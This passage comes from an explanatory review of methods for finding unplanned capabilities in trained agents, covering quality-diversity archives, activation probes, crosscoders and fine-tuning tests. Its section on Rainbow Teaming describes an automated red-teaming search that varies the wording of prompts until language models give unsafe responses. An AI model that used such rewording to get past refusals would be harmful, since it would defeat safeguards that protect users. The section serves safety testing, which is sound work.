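The user first chooses a score, such as a robot's speed, and a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises how the robot behaved in a run. The descriptor could be the average height of its body and the energy it used per metre. (The skill codes in DIAYN are drawn before a run, whereas a descriptor comes from measuring the run afterwards.) Dividing the range of each number into bins gives a grid of cells, and the grid with its contents is the archive. The algorithm then works as follows:

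```
1. Generate some random solutions and run them. Store each in the
   cell that matches its descriptor. If two share a cell, keep the
   one with the higher score.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its solution with random changes.
3. Run the copy, and record its score and its descriptor.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it beats the occupant.
5. Go back to step 2 until time runs out.
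```

Solutions compete only within a cell, so a slow gait survives as long as nothing else in its cell is faster. This also helps the search, because a mediocre solution in one cell can lead to a good one in a distant cell. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four stored solutions, they found that the lineages had crossed large parts of the grid.

Two numbers summarise an archive. Archive coverage, which differs from test-suite coverage, is the share of cells that contain a solution. Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that a solution could fill. Since that number is unknown, they use the number of cells that at least one run of any algorithm has filled. The quality-diversity score is the sum of the scores in all filled cells. Scores must not be negative, because otherwise filling a cell could lower the total.

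### What an empty cell means

Suppose a developer freezes an XLand agent and searches over worlds and goals to see what it does. The two descriptors are the share of the episode that the agent spends holding an object and the share it spends on an upper floor. With ten bins each, the grid has 100 cells, and the search fills 37, so archive coverage is 37 per cent. If the average score in the filled cells is 0.6, the quality-diversity score is 22.2. An archive with 74 filled cells and an average of 0.3 would get the same quality-diversity score, so it is best to report coverage as well.

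Each filled cell proves that the agent did something of that kind at least once. The 63 empty cells are harder to interpret, because a cell can be empty for any of three reasons:

- The behaviour may be physically impossible. If every episode starts on the ground floor and the climb takes at least 100 of the 900 steps, no agent can spend more than 89 per cent of the episode upstairs. The ten cells in the top bin will then stay empty for any agent.
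- The agent may be capable of the behaviour, but the search has not yet tried a world and goal that bring it out.
- The world may allow the behaviour, but the agent has not learned it.

Mouret and Clune give the first two reasons. The third arises only when the search must use a fixed agent. The developer could narrow down the reasons by running a second search, in the same worlds, that also varies the policy. Suppose this search fills 54 cells, 33 of which are also filled in the agent's archive.

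| Agent's archive | Second search | Cells | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled | Filled or empty | 37 | The agent can do it |
| Empty | Filled | 21 | It is possible, but the agent can't do it or the first search missed it |
| Empty | Empty | 42 | It may be impossible, or both searches missed it |

The second search missed four of the 37 cells that are certainly possible, so some of the 42 are probably possible too. For the 21, the developer could search for longer or briefly train the agent on the missing behaviour.

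All this depends on having few descriptors. With k descriptors and b bins each, the grid has bᵏ cells. At ten bins each, two descriptors give 100 cells, three give 1,000 and six give a million. If each cell held a five-second recording, watching all million would take 58 days without a break. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, mention a Voronoi division as an alternative to the regular grid. The user spreads a chosen number of points over the descriptor space, and each cell contains everything closest to one point. This caps the number of cells but makes them coarse. A thousand cells in six dimensions are about as fine as three bins per descriptor.

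### The robot that walked on its elbows

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) describes the most famous MAP-Elites archive, which was built to help a six-legged robot keep walking after an injury. Cully, Clune and colleagues first used a simulation to collect as many different gaits as possible. Each gait consisted of 36 numbers that set the rhythm and size of the leg movements, and its score was how far the robot moved forwards in five seconds.

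The descriptor was the share of time that each of the six feet spent on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After 20 million simulated trials, MAP-Elites had filled about 13,000 of them, or 83 per cent. Random sampling with the same number of trials filled 55 per cent, and its gaits averaged 0.06 metres per second, against 0.22 for MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites had filled 68 per cent after one million trials, but archives built with 40 million still held only about 13,000 gaits, so most of the remaining cells are probably impossible, or at least out of reach for a controller that can only repeat simple leg movements.

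One cell was for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground. Lehman and colleagues report that the team took it for granted that this cell would stay empty. When the search filled it, they watched the video and saw that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. (The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the robot had time to turn over.)

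Like the accidental discoveries in other experiments, this one began when a result contradicted a firm expectation. But the grid contained every combination of the five values for the six feet, including one that nobody would have bothered to test, so the team did not have to think of elbow-walking or happen to be watching at the right moment. Developers could use this deliberately by marking the cells they believe to be impossible before a search, then inspecting any that fill up.

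Archives can expose flaws in a simulator in the same way. Mouret and Clune evolved soft robots made of small blocks and sorted them by how much of the available space they filled and how much stiff, bone-like material they contained. The resulting map had a narrow strip of fast robots that filled only about 7 per cent of the space. All of them were upright sheets one block thick, and some quirk of the simulator let them move faster than thicker robots. Mouret and Clune estimate that ordinary optimisation might have needed hundreds or thousands of runs to reveal this, though they describe their experiments as preliminary.

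The descriptor affects whether an odd behaviour stands out. If Cully and colleagues had sorted gaits by the energy each leg used, the elbow walk would have shared a cell with ordinary gaits. The archive would have kept it only if it was the fastest gait in that cell, and even then nobody would have had a reason to look at it.

Cully and colleagues found mixed evidence on how much the choice of descriptor matters. The injured robot usually found a working gait in about a minute by trying promising ones from the archive, and the results were similar when the researchers picked six descriptors at random from a list of 63. They also tested a robot arm under 14 damage conditions, using archives sorted only by the gripper's final position. The arm reached its target every time in 12 of the conditions, but in only 60 and 80 per cent of attempts in the other two. Cully and colleagues say the archive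 lacked the movements needed in those two conditions, and they mainly blame the descriptor.

### Searching for an agent's mistakes

The six-legged robot's archive shows what its body can do under some controller. To learn about an agent that has finished training, the search must keep the agent fixed and vary the situations it faces. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called MADRID that does this. The paper applies MADRID to TiZero, a policy that had trained for 45 days to play simulated eleven-a-side football and had beaten earlier methods by a large margin.

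Each solution in the archive is a set of starting positions for the ball and the 20 outfield players, which the algorithm varies with small random shifts. The archive has one cell for each combination of 160 areas of the pitch where the ball can start and 51 reference policies, or 8,160 cells in all. The reference policies are 48 checkpoints from TiZero's own training and three simple bots that come with the game.

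The score is an estimate of regret, which measures how much worse an agent does than the best possible player would. Nobody has a perfect football policy to compare with, so MADRID uses the reference policy instead:

```
regret  ≈  V(reference against TiZero) − V(TiZero against TiZero)
```

V is the average result of four attempts, each scored 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second team scores and 0 if neither does within 128 steps. Suppose the reference policy scores in three of four attempts from some position and nobody scores in the fourth, so its value is 0.75. When TiZero plays itself from the same position, it concedes once and nobody scores in the other three attempts, so its value is −0.25. The estimated regret is the difference, 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1.

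Average regret was slightly below zero on random starting positions, as one would expect if TiZero is the better player. But MADRID found positions with high regret all over the pitch. In about 90 per cent of the positions in its archive, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero.

Samvelyan and colleagues then watched TiZero play from the positions with the highest regret and saw behaviour that was hard to infer from its results in ordinary matches. TiZero often passed to clearly offside players and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted, and its defenders tried to block opponents rather than tackle them. In one case, three defenders failed to stop an attacker who walked past them and scored.

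Regret estimates based on four attempts per position are noisy, and the algorithm keeps the highest ones it obtains, so some of the regret in the archive is probably due to chance. Chance is a poor explanation, though, for errors as consistent as the offside passes. Anyone who uses the method should still replay the stored positions before relying on them. Some positions might also never arise in a real match.

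MADRID searches for weaknesses, but a developer looking for unplanned capabilities wants to know what an agent does unexpectedly well. Reversing the sign of the score might help, because the search would then collect positions from which the final agent scores a goal and earlier checkpoints don't. Those positions could reveal a recently learned skill, though the developer would still have to watch the games to identify it. MADRID's axes describe only where the ball starts, so an offside pass and an own goal can belong in the same cell, and the archive keeps just the one with the higher regret.

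### The same search on language models

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID's framework as broad enough for other kinds of systems, including ones that affect billions of users. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) had already applied the idea to language models in *Rainbow Teaming*. Their search varies prompts and leaves the model unchanged. In the main experiments, the grid crosses ten risk categories with ten prompt styles, and for each cell the algorithm looks for the prompt that draws the most unsafe response.

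One language model rewrites a stored prompt to suit a different cell, and another compares the target model's response to the new prompt with its response to the prompt already in that cell. Samvelyan and colleagues use comparisons because a score on a fixed scale can reach its maximum, after which the search can't recognise further improvement. For every model they tested, more than 90 per cent of the prompts in the final archive drew unsafe responses. Those models all date from 2024 or earlier, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

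The grid is always full because the program chooses a cell first and then has a model write a prompt for it, so only the success rate is informative. The result still matters for capability testing, because a model that refuses a plain request but complies when the wording changes has a latent skill that a test suite of plain requests would miss. But the researchers wrote the list of risk categories themselves, so the search could more easily find new ways to trigger a known kind of response than find a kind nobody had thought of.

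Storing one prompt per cell also discards many others. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several in each cell, and against one model it collected about 100 times as many distinct prompts as a method that keeps only one.

### Learning the descriptors

Mouret and Clune acknowledge that MAP-Elites can't add new types of cell during a search, so an archive can't represent a difference that its designer did not consider. Two ways around this are to store tasks that a language model proposes, or to have a neural network learn the descriptors from the agent's raw sensor data.

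AURORA, the best-known method of the second kind, alternates between searching and learning. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) explains the procedure. An encoder, which can be a neural network, compresses the long record of each run from the robot's sensors into a few numbers that serve as the descriptor. After a period of searching, AURORA retrains the encoder on the larger collection of behaviours, recalculates all stored descriptors, and resumes the search.

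The learned descriptors work well by the usual measures. In *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021), AURORA collected varied, high-scoring behaviours in a maze, with a six-legged robot and in air hockey, without hand-written descriptors. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) found that AURORA performed only slightly worse than MAP-Elites with hand-chosen descriptors. These experiments measured how good and how varied the behaviours were, but did not test whether AURORA finds capabilities that a hand-made grid would miss.

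It might well find some, but someone still has to choose the sensors from which the descriptors are learned and how many numbers the encoder may use. An encoder trained to reconstruct its input tends to preserve whatever takes up most of the data. In a camera image from XLand, that could be the colour of the floor, while the slab that the agent has just frozen in place might cover only a few pixels. Retraining the encoder also changes the distances between stored behaviours, so a developer can't easily tell whether an archive has grown more varied or the encoder has merely spread the same behaviours further apart.

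Learned descriptors are also hard to interpret. The 2021 experiments used up to ten of them, and a grid with ten bins for each would have ten billion cells. Even a map with only two would have unlabelled axes. Cully's team noticed the elbow walk because they knew which behaviour its cell represented and were sure the cell would stay empty. They could not have picked out that cell on a map with learned axes.

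## Reading concepts from the networks of game-playing agents

Tournaments, skill lists and archives all record what an agent does. To choose each action, its network also computes many things that may never show in a test. In every run, the delivery robot imagined earlier predicts where pedestrians will walk, although it has never followed anyone. A developer who could read those predictions from its network would have an early sign that the robot has a latent skill at tracking people.

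The standard tool for reading concepts from a network is the activation probe. An activation is the number that one unit in a network outputs for a given input, and a single layer can produce thousands of them. To test whether a chess network represents that a king is in check, a developer runs it on many positions, saves the activations from one layer, and labels each position "check" or "no check". They then fit the probe, a simple model that is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a weight and predicts the label from the total. They score the probe on new positions.

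The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could work out for itself whether the king is in check from any trace of where the pieces stand. A linear probe measures whether the network has put a concept into a form that is easy to read. The network can't add information about a position that its input lacked, but it can make that information easier to read, much as decrypting a photograph lets people recognise a face in it.

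### What a score has to beat

Suppose the probe for check is right 90 per cent of the time. To judge that figure, the developer needs to know how accurate the same kind of probe is without access to the trained network's activations.

The developer can compare a probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on the raw input and on an untrained network of the same design. If a probe that receives only the positions of the pieces does nearly as well, at 88 per cent for example, the trained network has added little. The untrained network's random weights mix the input into thousands of new numbers, some of which may help a linear probe by chance, so only the improvement over this score is due to training. The developer can also shuffle the labels to see how high a probe can score when there is no concept to find. If 90 per cent of the positions contain no check, a probe that always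 answers "no check" scores 90 per cent with both real and shuffled labels.

A probe that beats all these comparisons still shows only that the activations contain the concept. To find out whether the agent's choices depend on it, the developer has to change the activations, for example by pushing them in the direction the probe associates with check, and see whether the network picks a different move.

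### When AlphaZero acquired chess concepts

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a separate search procedure uses the network to examine possible continuations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) applied activation probes to the network alone.

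Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores a position by adding up components such as material, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The researchers added 116 more, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. For each concept, they fitted a separate linear probe at each of the network's 20 layers and at many checkpoints in a training run of a million steps. Each layer has 16,384 activations, and a penalty forced the probes to use only a small fraction of them. The positions came from human games and stayed the same throughout, so any change in a probe's score had to come from a change in the network.

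Most of the change happened in the first eighth of training:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 to 30,000 | The network learned roughly what each piece is worth |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | It adopted standard opening moves |
| About 32,000 | Probe scores for many concepts began to rise, and king safety, threats and mobility began to help predict its estimate of who will win |
| 64,000 | From the tenth layer on, probes explained over 75 per cent of the variance in Stockfish's total score |
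| 128,000 | The scores of these probes levelled off |

The checkpoints' play fits this timing. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, studied games between the checkpoints before seeing the other results. He judged that the checkpoint at 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of material, while the one at 32,000 had a solid grasp of it.

A second training run developed the concepts in much the same way, but similar concepts did not lead to the same play. When McGrath and colleagues compared four runs on the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two strongly preferred one reply and the other two strongly preferred another. Both replies are good, so neither group had learned something false, but a developer could not have predicted the choice from the list of concepts alone.

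Probe results also depend on which layer a developer examines. In well-trained checkpoints, the probe scores for threats and differences in material peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply. Later layers had either discarded this information or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A developer who examined only the final layer could have concluded that the network ignored threats.

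A low score is ambiguous for other reasons too. McGrath and colleagues describe a hypothetical network that marks a capturable queen on whichever square it occupies. A probe limited to a few activations would learn to check the squares where queens are most often in danger and miss the rest, even though the network encodes this information for every square.

A probe's mistakes can reveal differences that nobody put on the list of concepts. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 cases where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula can ignore such half-finished exchanges because its search plays them out, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently factored in the capture.

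For comparison, the researchers fitted probes to the raw input and to random targets. Their earliest checkpoints served much the same purpose as a separate untrained network, which they did not use. They did not alter any activations, and they acknowledge that their probes measure correlation and can't show what causes a move.

### Encoding and use come apart in Hex

In the board game Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their two edges with an unbroken chain wins. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde et al., 2022) studies an agent that learned Hex on a nine-by-nine board with AlphaZero's method. It combines activation probes with tests of play, because a network can encode a concept without using it.

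They chose nine patterns that human players know. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces of one colour with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

For each pattern, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, some with it and some without, and fitted probes to 21 checkpoints. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way. The rearranged boards contained the same information, but the patterns no longer meant anything in Hex. The researchers subtracted accuracy on the rearranged boards from accuracy on the real ones. If a probe scored 95 per cent on real boards and 70 per cent on rearranged ones (invented figures), only the 25-point difference would count as evidence of the concept.

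The behavioural tests used 100 boards per pattern. In the tests for the bridge and similar patterns, the opponent attacks the pattern, and the agent wins if it replies correctly and loses otherwise.

The agent began to do better on these tests about halfway through training, before the probes' accuracy began to rise. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search found the right replies first and that the network learned the patterns later, as it trained to imitate the search. A developer who relied on probes would therefore have noticed the capability late. By the end of training, the agent could use all the patterns of this kind to win.

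Passing such a test doesn't prove that the agent uses the particular pattern. In each of these tests the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so the agent might pass just by blocking such chains in general. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the agent did somewhat better on some patterns than on others.

The agent did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whichever player fills them, and with a related kind of cell that is also pointless to fill. At the end of training, it still made these useless moves in 25 per cent of the tests. The probes also detected these patterns less well. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent has no reason to avoid a wasted move that doesn't change who wins. If so, the useless moves reflect what training rewarded more than what the agent could learn to recognise, and rewarding quick wins might remove them.

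Finding that a network encodes a concept therefore doesn't show that the agent uses it, or vice versa. An agent with a search procedure can use a concept that its network doesn't yet encode. A concept that the network encodes but that never affects the agent's behaviour is a candidate for a latent skill.

### Changing the activations to test for planning

Lovering and colleagues didn't test whether errors in the network's encoding of a pattern lead to errors in play. Two later studies did intervene on networks, and both looked for the ability to plan several moves ahead, which nobody had built in.

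*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine similar to AlphaZero. The researchers switched off the engine's search and studied only the network that proposes moves. This network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to see where information is stored.

In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. A network that looks ahead would need to represent the rook's later move somewhere, and the h4 square is a natural place, whereas a network that only recognised a promising arrangement of pieces could find the knight move without processing h4 differently from other squares.

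To test this, the researchers used activation patching. They made a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network's. They ran Leela on both boards and copied the activations for one square, in one layer, from the run on the altered board into the run on the original. If Leela then gave the right move a lower probability, the replaced activations had contained information it needed to choose that move.

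In the tenth of 15 layers, patching the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The researchers excluded the first move's square and the square altered on the board from the comparison because both matter for obvious reasons. Among the other 61 squares, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

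They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, blocked this route and reduced the log-odds of the right move by over 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles. An activation probe predicted the player's best second move with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

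From 900,000 puzzles, Jenner and colleagues kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because look-ahead was most likely to be at work there. These were not typical positions, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the behaviour varies a great deal with the position. Cruz also reports that the network can process information about boards up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

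The second study, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can make the level unsolvable with one careless push. The agent has no built-in simulator for trying out moves, but its network has a memory and performs three rounds of computation before each action. Bush and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Taufeeque and colleagues that such agents play better when they get extra computation. This is some behavioural evidence of planning, but a collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same improvement.

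Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They could label these concepts only after an episode was over, because the labels describe what the agent went on to do. Each probe read the 32 activations for one square and chose among five answers (four directions and "never"), so it had only 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes that received the board itself.

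The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The researchers could watch the agent extend a path forwards from a box and backwards from a target, or abandon a short route that turned out to be blocked. They could also steer the agent into carrying out different plans by altering its activations to insert them. The agent's own plans emerged during training at the same time as its ability to benefit from extra computation. These results are strong evidence that the agent plans, but the researchers had to guess the right concepts before they could probe for them.

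A network can also look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to determine whether look-ahead fails there or works normally and is then overridden. It concludes that learned priors, the network's general preferences about moves, override look-ahead. A developer who saw only the chosen move on such puzzles would underestimate what the network can work out.

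### XLand's internal maps

The XLand team studied their agent's internal states with a method that needs labels only at the end. They recorded activations from 30,000 episodes and fitted a self-organising map (also known as a Kohonen network) to them. The map is a disc of points, each representing a typical pattern of activations. For each recorded pattern, the software finds the closest point and moves that point and its neighbours on the disc slightly towards the pattern. Similar internal states therefore end up close together on the map.

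The researchers only then chose some properties, such as whether the agent was holding an object, and calculated how often each was true at each point on the map. If a property is true in one region and false elsewhere, the agent's position on the map shows whether the property is true.

They measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates when the property is true and when it is false. Always answering "no" scores only 0.5, however rare the property is. The team counted a property as represented if its balanced accuracy was at least 0.8.

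By this standard, the agent represents whether it is currently in a rewarding state, even though it can't see its score. Training helps explain this, because it used the reward to teach the network to estimate future reward, and recognising success helps with that. Still, the result shows that the network connects the goal's formula with the objects in view.

The researchers also found from the maps that the agent did not represent the state of every relation in its goal, and they conclude that it attends mainly to the option it is pursuing. This negative result is weaker than the positive one, because a flat map mostly reflects the largest differences between internal states. An activation probe trained specifically on the other relations might still find them.

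In the world without a ramp, the agent's internal estimate of future reward rose rapidly after it had frozen the propped slab and could see the pyramid beyond. This fits the modest explanation that the agent recognised a ramp once chance had produced one, but an agent that had intended to build a ramp might also have become more confident at that moment. The probing method used on the Sokoban agent could help to decide between chance and planning. If a probe could predict from the activations before a throw where the slab would come to rest as a ramp, planning would be the better explanation. The developer would need many such episodes to fit the probe.

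### Concepts without a prepared list

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract from AlphaZero chess concepts that people might not have. They compared two versions of the program that differed by 75 Elo points and kept only positions where the two chose different moves, so that any concepts they found would probably have been learned late in training.

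For each position, AlphaZero's search provides a line of play that the program prefers and others that it considered and rejected. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference and that it corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. They looked for the simplest direction v that separates the lines:

```
minimise    ‖v‖₁
such that   v · z⁺(t)  ≥  v · z⁻(t)    at every step t
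```

where z⁺(t) are the activations t moves into the preferred line and z⁻(t) those at the same point in a rejected one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, sets most of them to zero. For concepts that the program avoids, the inequality is reversed. No person has to name the concept or label a position.

This procedure produces many directions that are useless or apply to a single position, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. They first checked whether an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero could learn each concept. The checkpoint agreed with AlphaZero's preferred move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This training improved its test results more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

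They then tested the concepts for novelty, using activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and the same number in human games. They kept a concept only if combinations of the AlphaZero activations reconstructed it better than combinations of the human-game activations. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

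To check that such directions affect play, the researchers used concepts that people had already labelled. Adding a concept's direction to the activations made AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, and the effect was larger for the directions that fitted their concept best.

Finally, four top grandmasters tried to learn the new concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages and puzzle totals imply these counts:

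| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

All four grandmasters improved, but one did so by only a single puzzle. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines, and they acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. Practice or easier puzzles could therefore explain part of the gain. The grandmasters' comments are perhaps better evidence that the ideas were unfamiliar. The players called some moves "something new" and "not natural", and one plan advanced a pawn in front of White's king to gain space.

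This is the most promising of the chess studies for finding unplanned capabilities, because its method could find a concept that nobody had thought to look for. But the method returns a direction and a set of example positions without describing the concept. Working out what the examples had in common took some of the best players in the world, and even they missed some of the ideas. The method also relies on a search procedure that records rejected lines of play, which the XLand agent doesn't have. A developer might instead compare episodes in which a later checkpoint succeeds with episodes in which an earlier one fails at the same task.

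### Comparing language-model checkpoints from inside

Developers of language models similarly want to know what a new checkpoint has learned in further training that the old one had not. The simplest internal comparison is to run both checkpoints on the same text and subtract one's activations from the other's. This shows where they differ, but the difference can mix many changes.

A crosscoder tries to separate them. It is a small additional network that learns to describe the activations of both checkpoints with one shared set of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

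```
old activations  ≈  f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + f₃u₃ + …
new activations  ≈  f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …
```

Here fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active on a piece of text, and uᵢ and vᵢ are its directions in the old and new checkpoints. If uᵢ is close to zero and vᵢ is not, the feature seems to exist only in the new checkpoint. The developer then reads the texts where the feature is most active and tries to work out what it represents. As with the chess concepts, nobody has to list the candidates in advance.

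A feature can look new even though the old checkpoint had a faint version of it, because the penalty that keeps most features inactive can also shrink a weak direction to zero. The crosscoder could also miss a new capability if training leads a model to act on something it already encoded, since both checkpoints may then have the same features. For example, training might make a chess network rely more on its own look-ahead. Adding the supposedly new direction to the old checkpoint's activations can help detect the first error. If this produces the behaviour, the old model could already make use of the concept, and training may only have made it easier to trigger.

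## Further training and new goals as tests for latent skills

When an agent fails a test, it may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but lack a cue to use it. For example, the delivery robot imagined earlier would fail a test of following someone if nobody could give it that order. A developer can check by giving the agent a new kind of goal or a little further training on the task it failed. If it then succeeds very quickly, it probably had most of the skill already. But success after further training could also mean that the agent learned the skill during that training.

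### Thirty minutes of extra training in XLand

Stooke and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their XLand agent. They fine-tuned it on a number of new hand-written tasks, continuing its training on one narrow task at a time for 100 million further steps (about 30 minutes). They deliberately kept the set-up plain, with no population of agents, no filter to choose tasks and no tuning of the settings. For comparison, they trained a new network from scratch for the same number of steps.

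| Agent | Average reward as a share of 900 |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the task | 9% |
| XLand agent, zero-shot (no training on the task) | 39% |
| XLand agent after fine-tuning | 77% |

An agent would have to earn reward at every step of an episode to score the maximum of 900. Even a perfect player needs time to reach the objects, so all three agents were closer to the best achievable score than these percentages indicate.

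Fine-tuning raised the reward on every task, by 340 per cent on average. This figure is probably the average of each task's percentage gain, which would explain why it is so much larger than the rise from 39 to 77 per cent, which is less than a doubling. A few tasks with very low starting scores can dominate such an average. For example, if reward rises from 20 to 200 on one task and from 400 to 600 on another, the gains are 900 and 50 per cent, which average 475 per cent, but total reward rises by only about 90 per cent.

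In the most interesting case, the other player tries to stay near the agent, and the agent has to get that player onto a particular floor. The agent never earned reward zero-shot, but it succeeded consistently after fine-tuning. Stooke and colleagues had attributed the earlier failure to a lack of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want or believe, and they describe the fine-tuned agent as having learned to coax the other player to the floor.

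The agent may have learned one route rather than how to manipulate the other player. The other player follows the agent everywhere, so the agent only has to walk to the right floor and wait. It could already find its way to floors, and an XLand world always starts in the same state. To test this, a developer could put the fine-tuned agent in new worlds, with some players who follow it and others who keep away. An agent that had learned to manipulate others should change its approach when the other player doesn't follow.

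### How much faster than a beginner?

One way to compare a trained agent with one that starts from scratch is to set a target score, count the steps each needs to reach it, and divide the untrained agent's count by the trained agent's. This ratio is more informative than the agents' scores after a fixed number of steps.

In the following invented example, the target is a reward of 450, and the developer has added a third agent that has practised only walking around and finding objects.

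| Starting point | Steps to learn to lead a player | Steps to learn to stack three slabs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent under test | 4 million | 60 million |
| Agent trained only to find objects | 10 million | 80 million |
| Untrained network | 120 million | 90 million |
| Untrained ÷ agent under test | 30 | 1.5 |

The agent under test learned to stack slabs only one and a half times as fast as a beginner, so it must have learned most of that skill during the test. It learned to lead another player 30 times as fast as a beginner, so it must have had much of the necessary ability before the test. A developer without a control might record both as latent skills, because the agent would master both tasks within a budget of 100 million steps.

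The comparison with the third agent shows that practice at finding objects is enough to make an agent 12 times as fast as a beginner. That leaves a factor of only 2.5 for anything more specific to leading. Without this comparison, the developer might have credited the agent with social skills when most of its advantage came from knowing how to find objects.

The ratio also depends on the target. An agent may reach 450 almost at once and then need as long as a beginner to reach 800. If the untrained network never reaches the target, the developer can calculate only a lower bound on the ratio. If it had still been failing after 200 million steps, the developer would have known only that the agent under test was more than 50 times as fast.

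### A skill that fine-tuning failed to find

Baker and colleagues proposed this kind of comparison as a general way to evaluate agents from open-ended training. They used five tests to compare their hide-and-seek agents with untrained networks and with agents rewarded only for novelty.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes slide behind a wall and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents |
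| Lock and return | Find and lock a box in a building with six rooms, then return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | Same final reward as untrained networks, but slightly slower to learn |

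The researchers repeated most tests with three random seeds and the blueprint test with six, so the small differences are uncertain. In the counting test, they froze the network and trained only a new output layer that read its memory. The counting test is therefore an activation probe for object permanence, the knowledge that things continue to exist when out of sight, rather than a test of fine-tuning.

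The shelter test is the most instructive because the agents were already known to have the skill. Hiders build shelters around themselves in the game, but when they had to build one around a cylinder, their experience gave them no advantage, and the ratio of learning times would have been slightly below 1. A developer who relied on this test would have concluded that the agents couldn't build shelters.

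Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were entangled, meaning that the network had no separate shelter-building routine to reuse for other purposes. They think the three gains came from features the agents had already learned for describing the world, and that success on the other two tests would have required reusing whole skills, which is much harder. Their method may also have limited the transfer of skills. Before fine-tuning, they reset each network's last layer, the layer that turns its internal results into actions, so the agents had to relearn how to act on whatever they knew.

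Agents from each of the six stages of hide-and-seek were also given the tests. Scores on the navigation tests, which require memory, improved during training. Scores on the construction tests had no relation to progress in the game, and the ability to count hidden boxes seemed to appear and disappear.

### Giving a Minecraft agent a way to receive goals

Sometimes an agent doesn't show a skill because users have no way to ask for it. VPT (Video PreTraining), a network, learned to play the building game Minecraft by imitating 70,000 hours of internet videos. Without instructions, it wanders about and does roughly what players do. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) added an input for goals and trained the network further, using about 1 per cent as much computing as its original training.

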